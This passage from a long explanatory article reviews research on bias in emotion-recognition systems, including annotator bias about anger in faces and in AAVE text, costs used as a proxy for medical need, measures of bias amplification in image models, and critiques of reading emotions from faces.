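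| Method | "Happy", larger network | "Happy", smaller network | "Angry", larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.9 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
| Uniform confusion | 4.6 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Gradient projection | 3.6 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Domain discriminative training | 7.6 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| Domain independent training | 2.9 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Triplet loss with action units | 0.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The triplet loss did best each time, but for anger its lead over domain independent training was much smaller than the variation between runs. The measure is only a difference in prediction rates, so a network that guessed at random would show almost no gap. The method can also be no fairer than the program that detects the action units.

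AffectNet's makers trained a network on the hand-labelled half of the dataset and used it to label about 540,000 more faces. Chen and Joo found similar gender gaps in both halves and concluded that the network had inherited the annotators' bias. For faces with both movements of a smile, though, the gap was 2.7 points in the machine-labelled half and 8.2 in the hand-labelled half. For faces with neither movement, it was 8.5 points in the machine-labelled half and 3.9 in the other. Gender made less difference to the network's labels than to the annotators' on clear smiles, and more on faces without one, where the image offers less evidence of happiness.

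### How people read anger in Black and white faces

Chen and Joo found no consistent racial difference in the labels. In two of the web collections, most of the faces were white, which left few others to compare. ExpW was more mixed, with more Asian faces than white ones. Its annotators labelled as happy 81.5% of the Asian faces, 83.3% of the Black faces and 81.0% of the white faces that showed both movements of a smile. However, the analysis by race covered only the label "happy", and the stereotype that psychologists have studied most is about anger.

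The psychologist Amy Halberstadt and her colleagues showed 178 prospective teachers in the south-eastern United States 72 short clips of child actors, half of them Black and half white. The researchers had checked every clip to make sure that the other expressions contained no anger. According to NC State's *Future Teachers More Likely to View Black Children as Angry*, participants were 1.36 times as likely to wrongly see anger in a Black child as in a white one (1.16 times for boys and 1.74 times for girls). Participants who scored higher on tests of racial bias were no more likely than others to wrongly see anger in Black children, but they were less likely to wrongly see it in white children. Screening annotators for prejudice might therefore narrow the gap without making the labels for Black children more accurate.

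A follow-up study with 152 American parents used forty expressions, none of them angry. Reynolds (2021) reports that the older the parents believed a Black child to be, the more likely they were to see anger that was not there. According to NC State (2021), they made this mistake significantly less often with white children. The review *Priors and prejudice* lists other studies in which people misperceived anger more often in Black faces than in white ones, especially if they were more concerned about their safety or had more implicit prejudice.

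Other experiments suggest the opposite. Li, Rawal and colleagues (2023), in *Masking our emotions*, showed 116 adults photographs of Black and white actors with six basic emotions or a neutral face, with and without medical masks. Participants wrongly saw anger more often in white actors than in Black actors (240 times compared with 159 when the faces were unmasked), the reverse of what the researchers had expected. They recognised real anger less often in Black actors (83% of unmasked faces, compared with 94% for white actors) and frequently called it disgust, yet rated it as more intense. Annotators who made the same errors would give Black faces too few "angry" labels and too many "disgusted" ones.

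Li and colleagues note that, unlike Halberstadt's experiment, theirs used adult actors and textbook examples of expressions, and its participants were not future teachers. Stereotypes have less influence on people's answers when the expressions are clear. The number of answer choices may also matter, since many studies that found an anger bias gave participants fewer emotions to choose from.

Racial bias in judging anger can depend on how many faces people see at once. In *The effects of race, gender, and alcohol cues on anger perception*, Summerell, Shuttleworth and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate anger on a 50-point scale in faces morphed from neutral to angry. When participants saw single faces, they overestimated anger more in Black faces than in white faces, by 0.6 points in one experiment and 1.7 in another. When they saw groups of twelve, they overestimated it more in white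 faces, by 1.7 and 1.9 points. Annotators of expression datasets usually judge one face at a time, so the single-face result is more relevant. The effect is small, but it can change the label on an ambiguous face.

The evidence about gender is more consistent, though not uniform. Summerell and colleagues found that participants overestimated anger more in men than in women in two of their three experiments. In *Angry facial expressions bias gender categorization in children and adults*, adults and children as young as five or six were more likely to judge an angry face to be a man's. But the same paper describes an earlier experiment in which people rated anger in androgynous faces as more intense when the hairline was female. Label bias is therefore likely in datasets of faces, but developers can't assume its direction from the stereotype and have to measure it for the particular annotators,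 faces and answer options that produced the labels.

### Anger in African American English

Halberstadt's participants were mostly white, and annotators from the group being judged might give different labels. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested this with tweets. It compared how well emotion-detection software performs on General American English and on African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety with its own grammar and vocabulary. In AAVE, for example, "they be" followed by a description can express a habit. Tone can also differ. "You're a fool" is often playful among African Americans, while white readers may take it as an insult.

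The researchers selected 875 tweets from 2.7 million posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014. About half of the 875 had many features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Twelve annotators labelled the tweets for seven emotions, three of whom were African Americans who spoke AAVE. Only those three annotators' judgements counted for the tweets with many AAVE features, while the labels for the other tweets drew on all twelve.

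Measured against these labels, a widely used classifier called SpanEmo wrongly found anger in 25% of the tweets without anger in the General American group and 60% of those in the AAVE group. GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024, had a much lower false positive rate overall, but the rate was 2.8 times as high for AAVE as for General American. It also missed joy four times as often in AAVE. Latimer, a version of a GPT model given extra training on community histories and folk tales, did only slightly better on anger, with a ratio of 2.6.

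For joy, anger and disgust, the better-performing models' predictions matched the labels of the nine annotators who did not speak AAVE more closely than those of the three who did. The models' predictions and the non-speakers' labels also depended more than the speakers' labels on profanity and on reclaimed slurs, which AAVE speakers often use without hostility. One would expect these results if the models had learned their errors from people who don't speak the dialect.

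But Dorn and colleagues did not examine the labels that the models had learned from, or retrain a model on labels from AAVE speakers. A model trained on good labels but too little AAVE might also treat every swear word as a sign of anger. The three AAVE speakers reported more of every emotion than the outsiders did, in both groups of tweets, except for disgust in AAVE tweets. The difference between the two sets of annotators was therefore not just a general tendency among outsiders to find Black writers angry.

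The labels come from very few people. Two of the three AAVE speakers judged 76% of the tweets in the AAVE group, and only one judged the rest. Four of the twelve annotators also co-wrote the paper. The AAVE speakers agreed well about anger, scoring 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The other annotators scored 0.50. Dorn and colleagues call their labels "silver" rather than "gold" because a small sample can't represent a whole community. SpanEmo's error rates are also high partly because the researchers counted an emotion as present whenever the classifier gave it a score of at least 0.05. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false positives in both groups.

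Most of the models, when run on the full set of tweets, predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with a larger share of Black residents. Nobody had labelled those tweets, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was error. But a city or a researcher using such software to map residents' moods would conclude that people in those neighbourhoods were angrier.

### Labels taken from records

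Many systems learn from labels that were originally recorded for other purposes. A bank has records of which applications its staff approved, and an employer has records of whom it hired. These records are plentiful and easy to obtain, but they document what an institution did, which may differ from what it should have done. Amazon's hiring tool had this problem, as did a much older program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London.

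Stella Lowry and Gordon Macpherson described the case in *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 article in the *British Medical Journal*. In the 1970s a member of staff began writing a program to do the first screening of applicants. He studied how the school's selectors chose candidates and adjusted the program until it agreed with them at least 90% of the time. By 1982 it was screening all the applications. The Commission for Racial Equality later found that it gave lower scores to women and to people with names that did not look European, and that as many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview as a result. The program was a set of hand-adjusted rules, not a modern learning system, but the school judged it as such systems are judged, by its agreement with existing answers, and by that standard it worked very well. The selectors had been marking these applicants down before the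 program existed, and the program recorded their bias as numbers that an investigator could read.

An accurate record can also be the wrong label. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial system that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find those with the greatest medical needs, but the system predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. It did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients.

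Cost, however, depends on how much care a person gets as well as how ill they are. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less to treat than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the cutoff for automatically qualifying for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that if equally sick patients had had the same chance of qualifying, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

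The bias came from the decision to use cost as a measure of need. No annotator had misjudged anyone, and every bill may have been correct. The system would have passed an audit that compared predicted with actual costs, and a larger or more representative sample of patients would have had the same flaw. When the researchers and the system's developer replaced the label with one that combined costs and health, the racial difference in illness among patients with the same score fell by 84%.

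That remedy was possible because the hospital's records also contained diagnoses and test results, which gave the researchers a second measure of need. St George's had nothing comparable, since nobody could know how the applicants it rejected would have done as doctors. For faces, researchers can use action units to show that annotators label the same smile differently on a man and a woman, but not to determine which of the two was happy.

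## The view that the learning method adds bias of its own

Supporters of this view hold that the choices developers make in training a model determine how much bias it takes from its data, and that some of these choices leave the model more biased than the data were. Two networks trained on the same photographs, with the same labels, can differ in bias if one is larger, is trained for longer, or is shrunk afterwards to run on a phone.

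Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, argued in the essay *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021) that the learning method adds bias of its own. She compares training to building a house from a fixed supply of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer bricks for the other rooms. Standard training optimizes for average accuracy, which depends mostly on common cases. If developers also want a smaller model or a guarantee of privacy, accuracy tends to drop most on rare cases. One privacy technique limits how far any single example can change the parameters and adds random noise. Hooker cites a study in which this technique reduced accuracy most for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African American English. In her own work with colleagues, compressing a network preserved its performance on common features but worsened it on rarer ones, including some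 linked to gender and age. Stopping training early also reduces accuracy most on unusual examples, because networks learn them late.

Hooker also makes the practical argument that changing a model's design can take less work than repairing the data. To repair the data, developers must know in advance which attributes will cause trouble, and they need reliable labels for those attributes, which large image collections rarely include. Developers still need group labels for the test set, though, to find out whether a design change has helped a particular group. Hooker accepts that data matter, but she worries that if everyone calls bias a data problem, the people who design models will leave it to somebody else.

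In *Fuck the Algorithm*, the philosopher Catherine Stinson (2025) uses alphabetical order to answer some critics' claim that an algorithm is only mathematics and can't be biased. Alphabetical order is harmless for sorting people into queues at a conference. But when Toronto-area school boards used it to assign pupils to online classes in 2020, they ran short of teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. Most of the pupils whose names began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. The unfairness came from using a neutral rule to allocate a scarce good when names are unevenly distributed between ethnic groups, not from a correctable error in the list of names.

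### How a 90/10 link becomes 100/0

A classifier can exaggerate a link between group and label even if it has learned the link perfectly. In the earlier invented dataset, 90% of the Black faces were sad and 10% were happy. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that the classifier can make out only the person's race. For a Black face, its best estimate is a 90% probability of "sad", which matches the data exactly. But the classifier has to give one answer, and if it always gives the most likely one, it labels every such face sad.

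The system could reproduce the 90/10 split by answering "sad" at random nine times out of ten. It would then be right 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), whereas always answering "sad" is right 90% of the time. A developer who wants accuracy will therefore choose to always answer "sad", which exaggerates the split. The exaggeration shrinks as the expression becomes clearer, and a classifier that made no mistakes would reproduce the shares in the labels exactly.

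Researchers call it bias amplification when the link between group and label is stronger in a model's predictions than in its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, were the first to measure it in models that predict several related things about an image at once. They used a collection of photographs called imSitu, whose labels record an activity and who is doing it. Their bias score for an activity $o$ and a group $g$ is

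$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

where $c(o,g)$ is the number of images that show someone from group $g$ doing $o$. Men are the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, so the score for cooking and men is 0.33. In the model's predictions for new images, it was 0.16. The paper's summary describes this as a disparity that grows from 33% to 68%, but those figures are the gaps between women's and men's shares (roughly 67 minus 33, and 84 minus 16).

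Across 212 activities, the predictions were on average 5 percentage points more skewed by gender than the training data, although the skew grew in fewer than half of the activities. The average increase was 7.2 points for activities in which one gender made up at least 70% of the training examples. In images of serving, men did the serving in 40% of the training data but in only 12% of the predictions.

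Zhao and colleagues then required the men's share of the predictions for each activity to be within 5 percentage points of their share in the training data. Because this rule applies to shares rather than single images, their algorithm labels the whole batch, finds the activities that break the rule, lowers the scores of the combinations of gender and activity that appear too often, and labels the images again, up to 100 times. On the test images, this reduced average amplification from 0.042 to 0.025 and barely changed accuracy, but 102 of the original 149 violations remained. Cooking still broke the rule because men's share rose only to 20%, below the required minimum of 28%.

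Having to choose a single answer explains only part of the amplification. Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, repeated the analysis on imSitu using the model's probabilities as well as its final answers. If the model had learned only the shares in the data, there would have been no amplification in the probabilities. It was 0.032, compared with 0.097 in the answers. Correcting the probabilities brought their amplification close to zero but reduced amplification in the answers only to 0.067. Jia and colleagues suspected that overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples too closely, had made the probabilities too extreme, but did not establish this.

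### Which way the bias runs

A model that predicts both gender and activity can wrongly predict cooking because the person is a woman, or wrongly predict that the person is a woman because they are cooking. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, showed that Zhao and colleagues' measure mixes these two errors. They re-examined its results on COCO, another image collection, in which men made up 70% of the people pictured with keyboards according to the labels but 83% in the predictions. The model predicted keyboards in fewer pictures of men than the labels recorded. The increase came from the gender predictor, which was using the keyboard as evidence that the person was a man.

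The old measure can also get the direction of an association wrong when one group is much larger. Men appear in 56% of the COCO images with ovens, so the measure associates ovens with men. But men make up 71% of the people in the dataset, so ovens are in fact associated with women. The model exaggerated the association with women, but the measure recorded this as a fall in bias.

Wang and Russakovsky also noticed that the model answered "man" for 75.6% of the images, when the true figure was 71.2%. They adjusted the threshold for that answer until the overall shares matched. Measured amplification on COCO fell from 0.040 to 0.001, while Zhao and colleagues' constraint had only reduced it to 0.021. Most of the amplification that the old measure found on this dataset therefore came from the model answering "man" too often overall, not from exaggerated links between gender and particular objects.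 Wang and Russakovsky did not repeat the test on imSitu, so the result does not show how much of the cooking result has the same explanation.

Their own measure looks at one direction at a time. For the effect of group on label it is

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{A \to T} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{a,t}\big[\,y_{at}\Delta_{at} - (1-y_{at})\Delta_{at}\,\big]$$

Here $\Delta_{at}$ is the share of group $a$ that the model gives label $t$, minus the share that actually has it. $y_{at}$ is 1 if the group and the label occur together more often than chance would predict, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 60% of the women and 40% of the men in a test set are happy, and that a classifier labels 70% of the women and 35% of the men happy. Both figures have moved in the direction of the existing link, the women's by 10 points and the men's by 5, so the average is 0.075. A negative result would mean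 that the model had weakened the link. The formula measures the effect of group on predicted label, which is the relevant direction for facial expressions, where the worry is that a person's gender changes the predicted emotion.

Measurements of bias amplification can be unstable. Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of network five times each to judge whether celebrities' faces looked young. Each kind's accuracy hardly varied between runs, but its bias amplification varied so much that they could not say which kind was fairest. Of the 48 recent fairness papers they checked, 25 gave no error bars for their fairness measures.

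A system with zero amplification can still be unfair, since a model that exactly reproduces prejudiced labels would score zero. COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants in American courts will reoffend, showed almost no amplification in Wang and Russakovsky's test but a large racial gap in false positive rates.

### An experiment with artificial groups

With photographs of people, it's hard to tell what a network would have done if the data had been slightly different. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, avoided this problem by creating their own groups. They took standard collections of small pictures of clothes, animals and objects, randomly labelled half of the categories "positive" and the rest "negative", and trained networks to tell positive from negative. They inverted some of the images, as in a photographic negative,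 and used the inverted and normal images as the two groups. Inversion has nothing to do with whether a picture shows a shirt or a shoe, and networks can detect it almost perfectly.

A single parameter, $\epsilon$, controlled the bias. Hall and colleagues inverted each positive image with a probability of $\tfrac{1}{2}-\epsilon$ and each negative image with a probability of $\tfrac{1}{2}+\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is 0, inversion is unrelated to the label. At 0.3, 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones are inverted, and at 0.5 the label can be determined from inversion alone. The test images had the same bias as the training images. The researchers used the directional measure to compare predictions with labels.

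The networks showed no amplification when $\epsilon$ was 0. This is fair evidence for blaming the data, because the networks did not create a link where the data had none. At intermediate values, however, they consistently exaggerated the link, usually by more when it was stronger in the data.

How much the models amplified the bias depended on their design. Hall and colleagues varied the number of layers from 8 to 110, the width of the layers, and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. Each time, amplification was lowest for networks of medium capacity and rose on either side. They suggest that a small network can't learn much from the shape of a shoe, so it relies on whether the image is inverted, which is easy to detect. A very large network, they suggest, can learn both and uses inversion to raise its probabilities, which lowers the loss. Accuracy peaked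 at a weight decay of 0.00019, but amplification was lowest at 0.00052.

More training data always improved accuracy. It also increased bias amplification up to a certain point, perhaps because networks trained on very little data memorised chance features of the sample and never learned the real pattern. Beyond that point, more data reduced amplification.

Amplification also changed a great deal during training. With $\epsilon$ at 0.3, it was strongest early on, when the network was already accurate on images that fitted the pattern (such as inverted negative ones) but got most of the exceptions wrong. It then declined as the network learned to recognise the objects, and rose slightly near the end. When the researchers swapped the roles, making inversion the label and the object the group, the early predictions were less biased than the data, because the network again learned inversion first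 and inversion was now what it had to predict.

This suggested that amplification depends on whether the group or the label is easier to recognise. To test this, Hall and colleagues blended pairs of photographs, such as an aeroplane and a bird. One photograph determined the label and the other determined the group, and the researchers could make either more visible. When the group's photograph was faint, the networks weakened the bias. Amplification began to rise once the group's photograph was more visible than the label's, and became positive as the group's photograph grew more dominant.

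The groups were artificial and the tasks had only two answers, but the last finding could plausibly apply to faces. The program that Chen and Joo used to estimate gender was 94.5% accurate, whereas AffectNet's annotators agreed on the expression in only 60.7% of faces. The comparison is rough, since the annotators had eleven options and the program had two. Still, gender seems easier to read from a photograph than expression, and Hall and colleagues found amplification when the group was easier to recognize than the correct answer. They add that a developer who wants to check this has to build a classifier for gender or race, which many would prefer not to do.

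### Why networks prefer simple features

The experiment with inverted images depends on a general tendency of neural networks to learn simple features before complicated ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test in which Shah and colleagues joined two pictures into one. The first class combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the second combined a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to give the right answer. The trained networks, including larger ones, relied entirely on the digits, and replacing the photograph did not change their predictions. The 2026 paper later isolated the strongest components of networks trained on this task and found that the networks do pick up information from the photographs. A network may therefore have learned a feature that its answers do not depend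 on.

This happens partly because the training corrections shrink as the network gives the correct label a higher probability. With two classes, that probability starts at about 0.5. Once the digit alone has raised it to 0.99, the correction is fifty times smaller, too small to teach the network much about cars and trucks. Researchers call this gradient starvation. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found a similar effect in images of textures, where networks relied on a few coarse patterns even though the fine detail predicted the label better. The networks could learn the detail when the coarse patterns did not compete with it.

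A group is usually a less reliable guide to the label than those digits were. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a very small model to work out when such a feature takes over:

$$\hat{y} = w_c\,\beta_c\, y + w_s\,\beta_s\, a$$

The label $y$ and the group $a$ are each either $+1$ or $-1$, and they agree in a share $\alpha$ of the examples. $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ describe how strongly the true feature and the group show up in the input, and training adjusts the weights $w_c$ and $w_s$. If both weights start at zero, the first step raises $w_c$ in proportion to $\beta_c$. It raises $w_s$ in proportion to $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)$, because the group points the right way in a share $\alpha$ of the examples and the wrong way in the rest. The shortcut therefore takes the lead if

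$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

With a 90/10 link, $2\alpha-1$ is 0.8, so the group has to be 1.25 times as prominent as the true feature for the model to learn the group faster at first. With a 70/30 link it has to be 2.5 times as prominent, and with a 50/50 split the model never learns it faster. The true feature is always right in this toy model, so enough training would reduce the weight on the group to zero, which resembles the decline Hall and colleagues saw as training went on. But real expressions are ambiguous and their labels are noisy, so gender can remain useful to a network however long it trains.

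More data can also push a network away from a shortcut. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. They score a rule by adding the bits needed to describe it to the bits needed to correct its mistakes, and a lower total is better. Suppose a rule based on expression takes 1,000 more bits to describe than one based on gender but needs a quarter of a bit less correction per face. The gender rule then has the lower total for a set of fewer than 4,000 faces, and the expression rule has the lower total for a larger set. In their experiments, networks moved from simple features to complex ones in the order this theory predicts. The theory also implies that extra data can make a network worse if the complex feature is the unreliable one.

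Some of the preference may come from the structure of networks, since *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence of it even in networks with random weights. The training procedure also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with an idealised version of Muon, a newer method for adjusting parameters. A simple kind of network learns the strongest patterns in the data first when trained with gradient descent, while with the idealised Muon it learns them all at the same speed. This helps it learn patterns that are rare in the training set, but the paper also cites evidence that faster learning can make a network rely more on misleading features.

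### Are visible teeth a shortcut?

Models that recognize facial expressions may use visible teeth as a shortcut. In *Reading Smiles*, Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2025) took 3,500 faces from AffectNet, 500 for each of seven expressions, and had one annotator record whether the teeth showed. They showed in 378 of the happy faces, 146 of the sad ones and 112 of the neutral ones. The researchers then used ten general-purpose models that accept images, and one network trained specifically for the task, to label the emotions.

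The researchers' main measure is average recall, the share of faces with a given label that the model labels correctly, averaged over the seven expressions. Nearly all the models did worse when the teeth were hidden. The best model, which the paper calls GPT-4o and its appendix lists as GPT-4o mini, scored 0.56 on faces with visible teeth and 0.45 on the others. The specialised network fell from 0.46 to 0.39. One small model, SmolVLM, scored slightly lower than the specialised network on faces with visible teeth but higher on the others.

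Tsangko and colleagues interpret this as reliance on a shortcut, but the drop alone is weak evidence for that. They compared different photographs, and people who show their teeth may be making stronger expressions, which any observer would find easier to read. A model that used only teeth would show no drop. If it labelled every face with visible teeth happy and every other face neutral, it would identify all the happy faces in one set, all the neutral faces in the other, and none of the other six expressions in either, for an average recall of 0.14 both times. It is also debatable whether teeth are a shortcut for happiness in the way that a hospital's metal token is for pneumonia, because baring the teeth is part of how many people smile.

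The model's mistakes look like better evidence, but they have other possible explanations. Tsangko and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to report features of each face, and it sometimes reported visible teeth where the annotator had seen none. On those faces its average recall was 0.33, and it called most of them happy, including every one labelled surprised. The researchers conclude that it infers a smile from teeth and happiness from the smile. But the prompt asked for the emotion before the features, so the model may have chosen "happy" first and then reported features to match. It also labelled 61% of these faces correctly, compared with 50% of the faces where it correctly reported no teeth, so many of them probably were happy, perhaps with closed-mouth smiles.

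A better test would use pairs of photographs that differ only in the teeth, made for instance by editing the mouth and leaving the cheeks, eyes and brows alone. If a model's answer changed from "happy" to "neutral", the teeth would be the cause. The study shows that models do better on AffectNet faces with visible teeth, but without such a test it is unclear how far they depend on the teeth themselves. If they do, they would tend to misread people who smile with their mouths closed, and would be biased against any group in which such smiles are more common.

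### Amplification in newer theory and models

Hall and colleagues found no amplification without a link between group and label in the data. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, show that a model can still increase the difference in error between groups when the data contain equal numbers of each and no misleading correlations. They define amplification differently, as the error gap between groups in one model trained on everybody, divided by the gap between separate models trained on each group. If the separate models have errors of 10 and 12 and the joint model has errors of 9 and 15, the gap grows from 2 to 6, so amplification is 3. A joint model has to compromise when the groups' features vary in different ways or predict the answer differently, and the compromise can suit one group better.

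In their equations, the gap depends on the size of the model, the amount of data and the penalty on large parameters. There may be a best penalty or a best time to stop training, as Hall and colleagues found by experiment. Making the model larger does not always close the gap. The theory covers linear models and a simplified kind of neural network, and the researchers who developed it warn that real networks may amplify bias in other ways.

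Evidence from current generative models is mixed. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that language models typically exaggerate the biases of the people who wrote their training data and add new ones. Its example of a new bias is a preference for text written by language models over text written by people, which models are unlikely to have learned from human writing. But *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compared ten models with real data on drug use, diabetes and salaries, found amplification in only 15% to 44% of the effects it measured. Sometimes a model reversed the real pattern. One predicted more marijuana use among members of minorities than among otherwise similar members of the majority, although survey data showed less. Because the study didn't compare the models with the text they had learned from,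 it can't separate a stereotype in that text from bias that training added.

To separate them, researchers would have to follow a bias from the training data through every stage of training. *Position* (2026) says such studies are missing and calls for more research of this kind. It gives the example of a developer who wants a model to match official statistics on women's share of the workforce. Setting women's share in the training data to the same figure isn't enough, and no existing training method reliably produces that result.

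## The view that faces do not show emotion reliably enough to classify

Better photographs, corrected labels and different training methods can make an emotion recognition system fairer only if faces reliably show what people feel, which some critics doubt. If people express the same emotion with different faces, and make the same face when they feel different emotions, a network can't learn to identify emotions from faces, even with better examples. The hospital system that predicted costs instead of medical need also had the wrong target. Researchers could correct that target using patients' records, but no record exists of what the people in AffectNet's photographs felt.

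### Reliability, specificity and generality

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues made the most detailed case for this view in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They reviewed the evidence for what they call the common view, that each of six emotions has its own facial expression and that observers can read the emotion from it. They applied three main tests. A scowl is a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually scowl, and a specific one if people rarely scowl when they aren't angry. It generalises if both hold in other situations and cultures, and outside the laboratory.

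The figures are clearest for reliability. Barrett and colleagues draw on a summary of 47 studies, with 3,599 participants, that recorded people's faces during emotional events. The expected face appeared in 19% of the events on average, ranging from 15% to 25% for individual emotions. The correlation between the face and a measure of the emotion averaged 0.32, so either one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* cites a larger summary of 76 studies with similar averages of 22% and 0.31. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, Barrett says that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Angry people may also cry, smile or gasp, and people also scowl when they are concentrating.

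These figures describe how often angry people scowl, but emotion recognition software has to work out how often scowling people are angry. Suppose that a person is angry 10% of the time and scowls in 25% of the angry moments. If $f$ is the share of other moments in which the person scowls, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{angry} \mid \text{scowl}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.25}{0.1 \times 0.25 + 0.9 f}$$

If people scowl in 2% of the moments when they are not angry, a scowl means anger 58% of the time. If they scowl in 10% of those moments, a scowl means anger only 22% of the time. In both cases, a program that relied only on scowls would miss 75% of angry moments, even if it detected every scowl. The rate of scowling without anger is one minus the specificity, which Barrett and colleagues found that most studies don't report.

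There is even less evidence on generality. Barrett and colleagues found no studies that measured the facial movements of people in small, remote societies during emotional events. Researchers in such places have mostly asked people to judge faces.

A developer could object that a network need not look for a textbook scowl. It can learn any combination of movements that goes with anger, including ones that no psychologist has listed, so the 25% figure doesn't limit its accuracy. The study of professional actors partly tests this idea. Researchers used machine learning to look for patterns in the actors' facial movements in photographs, which they had posed for in response to detailed scenarios. Of thirteen emotions, only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable and specific patterns. Barrett argues in Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial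 movements* that if scowls had evolved to communicate anger, famous actors should scowl when portraying anger and at no other time. But a still photograph leaves out timing, voice and the person's usual expression, so the test doesn't rule out better results from richer recordings.

A developer training a network on feelings would also need to know what each person felt. Heart rate and other bodily signals do not reliably distinguish one emotion from another, so researchers rely on participants' reports, observers' judgments, or assumptions about how an event should make someone feel. Barrett and colleagues point out that "accuracy" in this field usually means agreement between people.

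### Expressions as social signals

In the psychologist Alan Fridlund's behavioural ecology view, a facial expression signals what a person wants or is likely to do next. A smile invites friendly contact and a scowl warns somebody to back off, but neither has to match a particular feeling.

In a 1991 experiment by Fridlund, people watched a pleasant film alone, with a friend, or alone while believing that a friend was watching it elsewhere. They smiled more when they were with a friend or believed a friend was watching too, but they did not report feeling happier. Barrett and colleagues describe similar results from two studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches. In the first study, only 8 of 55 winners made a full smile, with raised cheeks as well as raised lip corners, and all 8 were interacting with somebody at the time. In the second, 25 of 119 made one. Interacting with an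 audience predicted these smiles better than how happy the winner felt.

The same face can also mean different things in different places. Most Western psychologists treat a wide-eyed, gasping face as the expression of fear. Carlos Crivelli and Fridlund report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read it as a threat.

Fridlund's critics answer that people also make faces when they are alone. He replies that they may be imagining an audience, which is plausible but makes the theory hard to refute. Feelings and social aims also tend to go together, since people who are pleased often want others to know. The judo results nevertheless suggest a practical problem for emotion recognition, because people can react to a camera as they would to an audience. Employees who know that their manager will see the recording have a reason to smile whatever their mood.

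### The case for shared expressions

Ekman's best-known evidence that people everywhere share basic expressions comes from the Fore of Papua New Guinea, who had little contact with outsiders when he visited in the 1960s. He and Friesen told them short stories, such as one about a parent whose child had died, and asked them to pick the matching face from a few photographs. Most chose the predicted face, but they did not distinguish fear from surprise.

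Ekman also asked Fore people to show how their own faces would look in such stories. American students then watched videotapes of the poses and chose the emotion from six options. They correctly identified 73% of the poses for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust, while random guessing would give about 17%. They did no better than chance on surprise and fear. Barrett and colleagues note that the videotapes showed only nine people. They also cite a more recent study in which Trobriand Islanders looked at photographs that Ekman had taken of the Fore in daily life. The islanders chose the emotions he had assigned to the faces no more often than chance would predict.

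Research with students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States supports Ekman more clearly. When asked to show how they would express 22 emotions, the students shared a core set of movements for several of the emotions, including anger, fear and surprise. But such poses record what people believe an expression looks like, and Barrett and colleagues found that poses match the textbook faces much better than spontaneous expressions do. Any emotion recognition system trained on posed photographs has the same problem.

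Supporters of basic emotion theory attribute the weak results with spontaneous faces to display rules, which are learned cultural norms about who may show which emotion to whom. In an experiment by Ekman and Friesen, Japanese and American students made similar faces while watching unpleasant films alone. With an experimenter present, the Japanese students more often covered their distress with a smile. On this account, emotions and expressions are strongly linked, but people alter their expressions to follow display rules.

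Poor measurement could also make the link between faces and emotion look weaker than it is. If the coding of faces and the measure of emotion each had a reliability of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, an observed correlation of 0.32 would correspond to a true correlation of $0.32 / \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.6} \approx 0.53$. That would be substantial, but still far too weak to infer one person's feelings from one photograph.

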